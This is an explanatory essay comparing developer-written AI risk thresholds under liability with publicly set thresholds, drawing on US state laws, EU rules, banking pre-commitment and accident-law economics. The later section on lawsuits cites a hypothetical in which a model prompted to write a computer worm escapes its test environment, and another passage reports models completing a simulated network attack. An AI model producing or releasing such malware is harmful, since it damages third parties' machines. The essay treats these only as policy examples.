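# Letting AI Developers Set Their Own Risk Thresholds Under External Liability

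## What it means for a firm to write its own risk threshold

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish policies stating how dangerous a model may become before the company must add safeguards or stop work on it. The first such policy appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one. The companies set these limits themselves. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a developer knows its own systems best and will choose a sensible limit as long as it has to pay for the harm it causes. Critics want a public authority to set the limits, or at least want outsiders to approve or audit the developer's.

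OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested models such as deep research, a research assistant, before adding safeguards and judged them "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports this in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of the twelve policies. If the next model can give that help, what happens depends on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote itself. Under the version that METR compared, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI then may not release the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful and sufficient, and an internal group reviews and approves the reasoning behind the level.

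### The terms, and the three parts of a threshold

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm. A *risk threshold* is a stated level of risk above which a firm must add safeguards or stop. An example is "no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a worker". OpenAI's High level is instead a *capability threshold*, because it describes something a model can do. Developers use capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk thresholds. Microsoft defends qualitative levels of this kind by arguing that the understanding of frontier AI risk is still "nascent and evolving".

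Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen poses far more risk when millions of anonymous people can use it than when only ten vetted researchers can, even though its capability is the same.

A *scaling policy* is the published document in which a developer sets its thresholds and says what it will do when a model reaches them. The name comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; American statutes call the same thing a frontier AI framework. *External liability* is a duty to pay damages or penalties after harm. It comes from courts or statute, not from the firm's scaling policy.

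Setting any risk threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, how to measure it, and what the firm must do once the measurement passes that level. Ziosi and colleagues treat setting criteria, analysing risk and mitigating it as separate stages of risk management, and different parties can be responsible for each. A legislature could fix the acceptable level and leave the measuring to firms, or a firm could write the level and the test while a regulator decides the required response. In the OpenAI case, one company makes all three decisions.

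Developers who write all three parts set different biological limits. In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic's limit is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it. Google DeepMind asks whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI, which comes closer than the others to a true risk threshold. Meta counts what frontier AI would "uniquely enable", which seems to exclude help an attacker could get elsewhere. Microsoft has four levels and puts a model at the top one if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor with a known weapon. The same model could exceed one company's limit but not another's. Some policies also lack whole parts. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting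 deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

### Rules on means, rules on results, and rules on management

Regulators in other fields have long asked firms to write their own safety plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator intervenes. Under technology-based regulation, the regulator prescribes the equipment or steps a firm must use. Under performance-based regulation, the regulator sets an outcome, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, and lets the firm decide how to meet it. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at the planning stage. The firm must analyse its own hazards and write its own plan for controlling them, and the regulator fixes neither the means nor the result.

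Coglianese and Lazer argue that whether a government should prefer management-based regulation depends on how hard it is to measure the harm, or a good proxy for it, and on how similar the regulated firms are to one another and over time. If the harm is easy to measure, a rule on results is enough. If firms are alike and their technology is stable, the regulator can identify a good technique once and require every firm to use it. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where the harm is hard to measure and firms are varied or changing fast, because that is where firms have the greatest advantage in knowledge. The benefits remain "just potential", in their words, until the regulator finds a way to make firms weigh the public's interest in their plans and then carry those plans out.

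Frontier AI fits these conditions rather well. A regulator cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe by counting catastrophes, and a technique that suits this year's models may not suit next year's. This fit is a reason to choose management-based regulation, but whether it works depends on the firm's incentives. Coglianese and Lazer offer a small model of those incentives.

Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the firm's own gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns *M* only after it has planned, so it decides whether to plan based on the expected value, *E(M)*. Without regulation, the firm plans if *E(M)* is greater than *C* and carries out the plan if *M* is above zero. If both conditions hold, no rule is needed. If *E(M)* is less than *C* but *M* is above zero, the government need only require planning. Massachusetts takes this approach in its law on toxic chemicals, which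 requires firms to write plans for using less but not to follow them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had found. If *E(M)* is less than *C* and *M* is below zero, the government has to enforce both planning and carrying out the plan, with penalties large enough to outweigh the firm's losses. Coglianese and Lazer think this last case is probably the most common.

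A problem arises when a firm would gladly plan but would rather not act on everything it finds. If a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will turn up an improvement worth $1 million to it, *E(M)* is $100,000, and the firm plans if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will turn up a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, *E(M)* drops to minus $100,000 and the firm does better not to plan.

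AI developers in California and New York face a version of this problem, since both states penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. A large developer must write one, but it can promise little in it, and stricter enforcement gives it more reason to keep those promises vague. Coglianese and Lazer's remedy is to give the regulator enough access to the firm's data, and enough expertise, to judge whether the plan follows from the data. Without that, they expect firms to write plans that minimise their own costs.

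### Who writes what in four regimes

Three older regimes also leave part of the threshold to the firm. US chemical process safety rules, which date from the 1990s, require a plant that handles dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food plant finds the steps at which it can control a hazard and sets a *critical limit* for each, such as a cooking temperature. Under the Basel accords, the international standards for bank capital, a bank may, with its supervisor's permission, use its own statistical model of its losses (an *internal model*) to calculate how much capital it must hold.

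| Regime | Who sets the acceptable level | Who measures | Who writes the response | Who checks | What follows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemical process safety | The plant operator | The operator, through a hazard analysis that the rules require | The operator, on topics that the rules list | Federal and state inspectors; compliance audits every three years | Agency fines, workers' compensation, lawsuits |
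| HACCP in US meat plants | The plant, through its critical limits; the Department of Agriculture adds some limits on bacteria | The plant; the department also takes samples | The plant, which must at least fix the cause and keep tainted product off the market | Department inspectors, without prior approval of the plan | Enforcement against the plant; lawsuits, where victims can trace the food |
| Basel internal models | Supervisors, as a confidence level | The bank, with a model its supervisor has approved | Supervisors, as a formula for required capital | Supervisors, partly by comparing forecast with actual losses | Shareholders' capital absorbs losses; the supervisor can require more capital or withdraw permission |
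| AI scaling policies | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer and testers it selects; public enforcers can hold it to its own text | Fines for breaking the framework or a reporting duty; lawsuits under ordinary law |

The bank row differs most from the AI row. The Basel rules of 1996 on trading losses required a bank to estimate the loss that it would exceed no more than 1% of the time over ten trading days. The bank built the model that produced the estimate, but the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, chose the 1%. Banks could still make their estimates too low, but supervisors could check them against actual losses. If a model estimates one-day losses at 99% confidence, actual losses should exceed its estimate on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. If they exceed it on fifteen, the model is wrong.

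An AI developer that writes its own risk threshold chooses the word "meaningful", the test for it, and what happens after the test. An outsider who thinks the limit is too lax has no public number to appeal to.

The chemical and food regimes are closer to the AI case, because there too the firm largely decides how safe is safe enough. But the regulator still prescribes much of the analysis. Coglianese and Lazer note that the Environmental Protection Agency requires operators to write clear instructions for eight listed matters, from initial startup to equipment inspections. The food rules let a plant choose its limits but specify what it must do when it misses one.

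### What the law makes a developer write

Before California passed its law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that would draw on the industry's expertise, make companies publish what they do, and give outsiders ways to check it. The legislature then passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), known as SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee analysis described as a "very light-touch approach". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, with Illinois adding a yearly independent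 audit from 2028.

The main duties in SB 53 apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its models and the risks of using them inside the company.

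The statute specifies how severe a catastrophic risk must be but puts no number on its likelihood. The risk must be one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. It must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer decides what likelihood is acceptable. The developer can later change that threshold without anyone's consent, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

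Only California's Attorney General can enforce these duties, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer commits a violation if it fails to follow its own framework, but not if the framework sets a lax threshold. It also commits a violation if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

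New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's list of ten subjects almost word for word, but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them. The developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. The office can write rules and ask for further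 reports, but the text mentions no power to set or approve a threshold.

New York's RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original act allowed $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes. The state's Attorney General brings the cases and announced a dedicated AI unit for them in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

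The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), part of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them by standardised, state-of-the-art methods and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms. Providers can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice or by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to the text of the Code that the institute publishes, signatories commit to specifying their own criteria for accepting systemic risk and to using those criteria to decide whether to proceed. In the passage that METR quotes, they must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier beyond what the model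 has reached. These rules on the form of the criteria go further than California's or New York's requirements, but each company still decides how high to set its tiers.

European fines can be much larger than California's. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. In California, the same company would face at most $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest developer that counts as large.

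None of these penalties compensates victims. The RAISE Act does not let private persons sue for violations, though both state laws leave claims under other law intact. If a developer ignored its own framework and its model then contributed to $1 billion in damage, the developer would owe California at most $1 million per violation. If the prospect of paying for harm is to make developers choose their thresholds well, it has to come almost entirely from ordinary lawsuits for damages.

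## The case for letting developers choose the threshold and pay for the harm

If those lawsuits worked perfectly, a developer would pay for all the harm its models caused. According to a standard argument in economics, the developer would then choose the right amount of safety without anyone telling it what that amount is. This argument is part of the theory of accident law, which Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, did much to develop.

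### A firm that pays for all the harm

In Shavell's basic model, a firm spends *x* on care. An accident would do harm worth *L*, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as the firm spends more. Society bears the cost of the care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p(x)L*

The best level of care is the one that minimises this sum. Below that level, another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, and above it, less than a dollar. A firm that never pays for accidents bears only *x*, so it spends too little on care. A firm that pays for every accident in full expects to pay *x* + *p(x)L*, the same sum as society, so it minimises its own costs by choosing the level of care that is best for society.

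Suppose an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $100 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removes the risk costs $50 million a year. A developer that expects to pay nothing for the disaster saves $50 million a year by going without the safeguard. A fully liable developer would buy it to avoid $100 million a year in expected damages. If the safeguard cost $150 million a year, the liable developer would not buy it, and by Shavell's standard that would be the right decision.

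This gives the developer a risk threshold that nobody outside the company has to choose. The $50 million safeguard is worth buying whenever the yearly chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,000, the point at which the expected harm equals $50 million. If engineers could provide the same safeguard for $10 million, the threshold would drop to 1 in 10,000.

Liability can also give a developer a reason to withhold a model. If no safeguard exists and the model would earn $80 million a year, a developer that expects to pay $100 million a year in damages will keep it off the market.

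That last result depends on the kind of liability. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Negligence can produce the right safeguards if courts set the standard of care correctly, because a firm will usually meet the standard to avoid paying. But a developer that has met the standard pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no reason to hold back a model that is dangerous even with reasonable care. The court also has to decide what the developer should have done, which requires much of the technical knowledge that regulators lack. Under strict liability, the court only has to decide who caused the harm and how large it was.

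Under strict liability, though, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to protect themselves. Justia's *Liability Rules in Principle* notes that neither rule reliably produces the best care by injurers and victims together, even in theory. With AI, this matters more for cyberattacks, which companies can guard against by patching their computers, than for an engineered pandemic, which people can do little to protect themselves from.

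### What the developer knows, and how fast it can act

The case for liability over regulation rests largely on developers knowing more than regulators about the risks of their models. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), regulation fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator does not know enough. In the example above, a regulator who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 would expect only $10 million a year in harm and would not require the $50 million safeguard. The developer has tested the model and puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, so if it is fully liable, it buys the safeguard without being required to.

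The developer also has no reason to distort its estimate, since doing so would only mislead it about its own future costs. This is an advantage over the rules in Coglianese and Lazer's model that can discourage a firm from looking for hazards.

Even with all of a developer's test results, a regulator may not know the cheapest way to reduce the risk. *Bank Capital for Market Risk* (1996), a newsletter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, distinguishes a firm's advantage in information from its advantage in expertise. An AI developer might get the same protection from filtering a model's answers as from delaying its release, but at a very different cost.

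The developer knows more than the regulator, but it may still not know enough. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the developer believes it is 1 in 100,000, it expects only $1 million a year in damages and goes without the safeguard. Liability gives it a reason to pay for better tests, but no one corrects the mistake until the harm has happened.

Another argument is that a liable developer can change its threshold as soon as it finds a new danger in testing, while a regulator has to notice that its threshold is out of date and rewrite it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) similarly argues that tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries, lets a court judge each case on its facts after the harm, so no regulator has to foresee every danger.

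The same article warns that years or even decades can pass between a tort claim and a final judgment, and most viable claims settle without creating new law. This delay is a bigger problem under negligence, because developers have to guess what courts will eventually call reasonable. Under strict liability, they mainly have to forecast the harm, provided they know that courts will apply strict liability.

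### The Federal Reserve's pre-commitment approach

The Federal Reserve has considered basing a rule on this theory, in probably the purest form that any regulator has put forward. Its *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995), issued while the Basel Committee was preparing its internal-models rule, asked for comments on whether a bank could choose how much capital to hold against trading losses. Capital here means the shareholders' money that absorbs a loss before it reaches depositors or the deposit insurer.

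Under this *pre-commitment approach*, a bank would state the most it expected to lose on trading over the next period, perhaps three months, and hold that much capital. If its losses exceeded that amount, it would face a penalty that grew with the excess. The Federal Reserve suggested fines, higher capital requirements or limits on future trading. Supervisors might still review how the bank managed its risks, but they would not prescribe a formula for the capital.

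Two Federal Reserve economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, had worked out why a bank would choose a sensible figure. Kobayakawa (1998), in *Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking*, restates their reasoning. Let *C* be the commitment, *k* the cost of holding one dollar of capital for the period, and *r* the penalty on each dollar of loss above *C*. The bank's expected cost is the cost of the capital plus the expected penalty:

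*kC* + *r* × (expected loss above *C*)

Raising *C* by one dollar costs the bank *k* for certain. It saves the bank *r*, but only if losses turn out to exceed *C*. The bank therefore keeps raising its commitment as long as *r* times the chance of a breach is greater than *k*, and it stops when the two are equal:

chance of a breach = *k*/*r*

If capital costs 1% and the penalty is 100% of the excess, the bank chooses the commitment that its losses have a 1% chance of exceeding. Say it has a 5% chance of losing more than $100 million and a 1% chance of losing more than $200 million. At a commitment of $100 million, another dollar of capital costs one cent and saves five cents in expected penalties, so the bank commits more. At $200 million, another dollar saves only the one cent it costs, so the bank has no reason to go higher.

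The regulator never needs to know the $200 million figure. If it wants breaches in only one period out of 1,000, it raises the penalty to $10 per dollar of excess and lets each bank work out how much capital its own trades require. So a public authority still decides how much risk is acceptable, by setting the penalty rate. An AI developer under full liability would be in a similar position to the bank, except that the penalty would equal the cost of the harm.

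Phillips (1997), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, suspected that regulators could use similar incentives in far more areas. Marshall and Venkataraman (1997), in *Bank Capital Standards for Market Risk*, built a model to compare pre-commitment with fixed capital requirements and found that pre-commitment did better under most reasonable assumptions. A penalty of less than 5% of the excess was enough for a bank with a valuable business to lose, but the best penalty for a bank with little to lose could be more than 30%. However, the model assumed that regulators could observe how much each bank had to lose and how good its loans were.

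### The pilot, and why regulators did not adopt the approach

The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, organised a trial with ten American, Japanese and Swiss banks, including Citicorp and J.P. Morgan. The trial ran from October 1996 to September 1997, and before each quarter every bank told its regulator how much it was committing. Considine (1998) reports in *Pilot Exercise* that no bank lost more than it had committed, and that the banks considered the approach a viable alternative to internal models.

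The trial could not really show this. No bank had a trading loss in any quarter, so they would all have passed with a commitment of zero, as Parkinson (1998) pointed out in *Commentary*. One bank's trading profit was more than five times its commitment in every quarter. Markets were fairly calm, and the results included fees and spreads from customers, which could hide losses on the banks' own positions.

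The commitments were also generally well below what the internal-models rule would have required. The banks took this as evidence that the rule required too much capital, but it is equally consistent with the banks committing too little, and a year without losses cannot show which is right. The trial also did not test a fine. The banks assumed that the only penalty for a breach would be having to disclose it, and they wanted to keep it that way. Disclosure may have been some deterrent, since an article for the Bank of England (1997) quotes the Clearing House's president as saying that the banks saw a breach as a threat to their reputation.

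By 1998 the Basel Committee was not actively considering pre-commitment, according to Parkinson, a Federal Reserve official. Most regulators expected internal models to work well enough, and some openly doubted that pre-commitment could work. One difficulty was setting the penalty. To get the breach rate it wants from the formula *k*/*r*, a regulator must know *k*, the cost of capital, which differs from bank to bank. If a regulator sets a 100% penalty believing that capital costs 1%, a bank whose capital costs 3% will accept a 3% chance of a breach. Parkinson concluded that the right penalty would differ for each bank and depend on facts that regulators could not find out.

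Kobayakawa showed that a single penalty rate could lead a riskier bank to hold less capital, if risk means how widely its returns vary. Suppose one bank gains or loses $50 million every quarter with equal probability, and another usually breaks even but has a 2% chance of losing $100 million. With *k*/*r* at 1%, the first bank commits $50 million and the second commits $100 million, even though the first bank's returns vary far more. This is a limited problem, because capital is there to cover rare, large losses and the second bank could lose more. Still, a regulator cannot judge how risky a bank is from its commitment alone.

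A bank's managers and shareholders may also have different incentives. *Value at Risk and Precommitment* (Daripa and Varotto, 1998) argues that shareholders would pay the penalty while managers chose the trades. A manager who wants to be a star trader gains from a big win but does not share the fine for a big loss. Shareholders could impose tighter controls, but only by giving up some profit, so they would probably tolerate some excessive risk. The same could happen at an AI company where shareholders would pay the damages but executives decide when to release a model.

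The most serious objection was that a penalty means little to a bank that is about to fail. Kupiec and O'Brien later modeled this problem in *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (1997). In one example, a bank with $200 in insured deposits put $68 into risky securities. A penalty of $1 per dollar of excess loss did not change its plans, but a penalty of $2 led it to hold no risky securities at all. Penalties worked there because the bank also had profitable loans to make. In the model, if a bank had no profitable loans and could raise money and take market risk without limit, no penalty could stop it from taking as much risk as possible, because it would default and leave the penalty unpaid if its bets failed.

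Dowd (2002), in *Assessing the Pre-Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, drew the most negative conclusion. Dowd modeled the commitment as an option on the bank's capital and found that the approach works only when banks have unlimited capital and cannot fail, in which case it isn't needed. Marshall and Venkataraman's results are more favorable. Pre-commitment does well in their model even though banks can fail, but the model assumes that the regulator knows much more about each bank than a real regulator would.

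The Federal Reserve had seen the problem from the start and asked whether it should restrict the approach to banks with plenty of capital. Other sympathetic economists also wanted a backstop. Daripa and Varotto proposed that a bank that broke its commitment should return to fixed rules for a time. Parkinson liked this idea and suggested adding a minimum commitment.

Dowd's objection applies to AI whenever a disaster would cost more than the developer can pay. Banks were an easier case in one way, because a regulator could compare a bank's losses with its commitment every quarter, but an AI developer could choose a reckless threshold and go years without a disaster.

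### Who defends this view for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest case for using liability to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes storing explosives in populated areas. Developers would then be strictly liable for harm from the dangers that make the activity abnormally dangerous.

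Weil also proposes a way to hold developers liable for risking disasters too large for any of them to pay for. If a model caused a smaller accident that the developer could pay for, but that could have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk of that catastrophe. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and a 1-in-10 chance of a smaller accident of the same kind. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. If the court would award $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would also be $1 billion.

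The proposal would change American law considerably, since courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, so they would still need some of the knowledge that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. And the proposal works only for disasters that tend to follow smaller accidents, because courts need an earlier case in which to award punitive damages.

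Weil's proposal combines lawsuits with compulsory liability insurance, so an insurer would also have to judge how dangerous a model is before covering it. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, similarly respects the industry's knowledge but would shield developers from much tort liability if government-licensed private bodies certified them.

Writing in Lawfare, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung defend a more modest role for tort law, which they argue already applies to AI developers. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company's researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The company could be liable for failing to contain it. In another, a company releases a model without checking how criminals might misuse it, and someone uses it to do millions of dollars in damage. They think courts might also find this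 company negligent, but they expect states to disagree, as states have over gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings. They also note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, a step that Weil's proposal needs.

According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. This could give scaling policies some legal force. If most developers added safeguards at a certain capability threshold, a developer that didn't would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful. Developers as a group would also have a reason to keep the common standard from becoming too demanding.

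The three authors see lawsuits as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterwards, because harm can be hard to trace and damages can exceed what a company is worth. If they had to choose between tort law and administrative regulation for governing frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation.

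## The case for a threshold set by public authority

A regulator could let each developer set its own threshold and only check that the developer keeps to it, as California does. Or it could go further, deciding how much risk is acceptable and holding every developer to that level. The two main arguments for going further concern who has the right to decide and how competition affects the thresholds companies set for themselves.

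### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

If an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the people who fall ill will never have used it. They will not have agreed to the risk or had a say in how large it could be. Damages only partly address this, because they are paid after the harm and cannot compensate the people who died.

A developer may be the best judge of how much risk its model adds, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk the public should accept. Its tests might show that releasing a model raises the chance of a terrorist obtaining a biological weapon by 0.01%, but they would not establish whether that increase is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, conclude that regulators are ultimately "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Whoever sets a threshold has to weigh harms against benefits,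 decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how to treat uncertainty. A developer earns the revenue from a release and pays for the safeguards, so it is badly placed to make the first two judgments for everyone else.

Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold fixed in advance prevents motivated reasoning about what is acceptable. It does this better if the company cannot rewrite it after seeing the test results.

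### Public limits in nuclear power and aviation

Regulators of older industries often state these limits as numbers. In the British nuclear industry, Koessler and colleagues report, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Over 50 years, a person's chance of being killed would be about 1 in 200 at the upper limit and 1 in 20,000 at the lower.

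In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. A fleet that flew 10 million hours a year at exactly that rate would have, on average, one such failure in a century.

Both limits specify a level of harm and its likelihood, whereas California's law specifies only the harm, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

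The nuclear figures would not work for AI, though. Suppose a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that killed 1% of the world's population. Each person's risk of dying would be 1 in 1,000,000 a year, the level that British regulators call broadly acceptable. But the pandemic would kill about 80 million people, so the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year. A limit on each person's risk suits a plant that endangers its neighbours, but a model that could endanger everyone would also need a limit on total harm.

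### What competition does to private thresholds

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition can weaken the thresholds companies set for themselves. Companies word their thresholds differently and often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot tell whose are strictest. A company can therefore adopt a weaker threshold and still claim to be as careful as its rivals. If the weaker threshold lets it release models sooner, its rivals come under pressure to weaken theirs too. A common minimum would remove that advantage, and companies could still choose to be stricter.

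Their example is from April 2026. In one test, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as High for cyber risk and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, but Anthropic's scaling policy no longer had a category for cyberattacks, so the policy did not require any precautions, though Anthropic was free to take them.

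This is good evidence that private thresholds differ, but weaker evidence of a race, because it does not show that either company relaxed its threshold to keep up with the other. Full liability would also reduce the pressure to relax thresholds, since a developer that copied a careless rival would have to pay for the harm it caused, so the argument matters most where developers do not expect to pay.

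### How to build a common floor

Anterola and colleagues try to turn the companies' wording into minimum thresholds that an auditor could check. For deliberate misuse, they start from the harm that each type of attack can be expected to do in a year:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For each type of attack, the extra harm from the AI model is the harm calculated with the model minus the harm calculated without it. Adding up these differences gives the total extra harm from the model.

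Their baseline for phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords, is 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 in harm per success. That comes to $80 billion a year. If a new model raised the number of attempts to 88 million and the success rate to 11%, the total would rise to $96.8 billion, and the model would be responsible for the additional $16.8 billion.

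They then multiply the harm by a factor that reflects how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for open access through the company's own service and lower for access limited to vetted customers. It can be above 1 if people can download the model, because they can then remove its safeguards. Unlike a capability threshold, the result depends on who can use the model.

The method puts the extra harm from cyberattacks at $67.9 billion a year if the public can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues compare this with the $1 billion figure in California's law. To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access. The comparison is loose, because the legal figure refers to a single incident and most of the $67.9 billion comes from many small crimes.

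The estimate is also rough. It assumes that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, but the true figure could plausibly be between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the paper's own assumptions, and the estimate leaves out the ways AI helps defenders. Using the low figure for cybercrime would still leave about $14 billion in extra harm. Excluding all the simpler crimes, where the paper considers AI defences most mature, would leave about $18 billion. The conclusion about public access therefore holds up fairly well, at least if the paper's guesses about what AI adds are roughly right.

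Because of this uncertainty, the floor they propose does not depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model could complete the 32-step attack at all, with a fixed computing budget and a number of attempts chosen in advance. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run cannot decide the matter, but with the type of interval they use, a single success is enough. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of crossing the floor in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Requiring several successes would make the floor more reliable, but someone would have to decide how many.

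The paper found no defensible floor for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to estimate how many are attempted or how likely they are to succeed. An attacker also has to succeed at several stages, so the chances multiply. If someone has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly and a 1% chance of managing the practical work, the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that guaranteed successful planning would raise it only to 1%. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and outsiders cannot repeat the few trials that cover more of the process. Before anyone could set a number, experts would have to estimate how much AI helps with the practical stages, where, according to the paper, the barriers are already weakening.

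AI that speeds up AI research is the area with the most usable floor, and the paper reaches it without estimating harm. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress at double the normal rate, which the paper assumes lasts a year. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, the two are equivalent, because each adds one extra year of progress. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit either.

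The proposed floor is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, as measured by an index of test scores from the research group Epoch AI. On Anthropic's version of the index, Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days up to the release of Mythos Preview. That is about 44 points a year, or 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16, which is below the floor.

Outsiders can repeat this calculation from published scores, but it detects an acceleration only after it has happened and cannot show whether AI caused it. The threshold is also the least demanding version of what the three companies had already accepted. This makes it easier for them to agree to, but it isn't a public judgment about how fast is too fast.

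### Who would write the threshold in two American proposals

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has sponsors from both parties. It was introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, and referred to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under the bill (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), large developers would still identify their own risk thresholds, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write minimum requirements for their frameworks and review those requirements every year. The Under Secretary could presumably use this power to set a minimum threshold, though the bill does not require one.

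The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster carries $100 billion in expected harm, so it could pass if its expected benefits were $200 billion. The British nuclear limit does not allow benefits to offset a risk above 1 in 10,000 to a member of the public. Congress would have chosen the test, which gives it some public authority, but the people who benefited might not be the ones who bore the risk.

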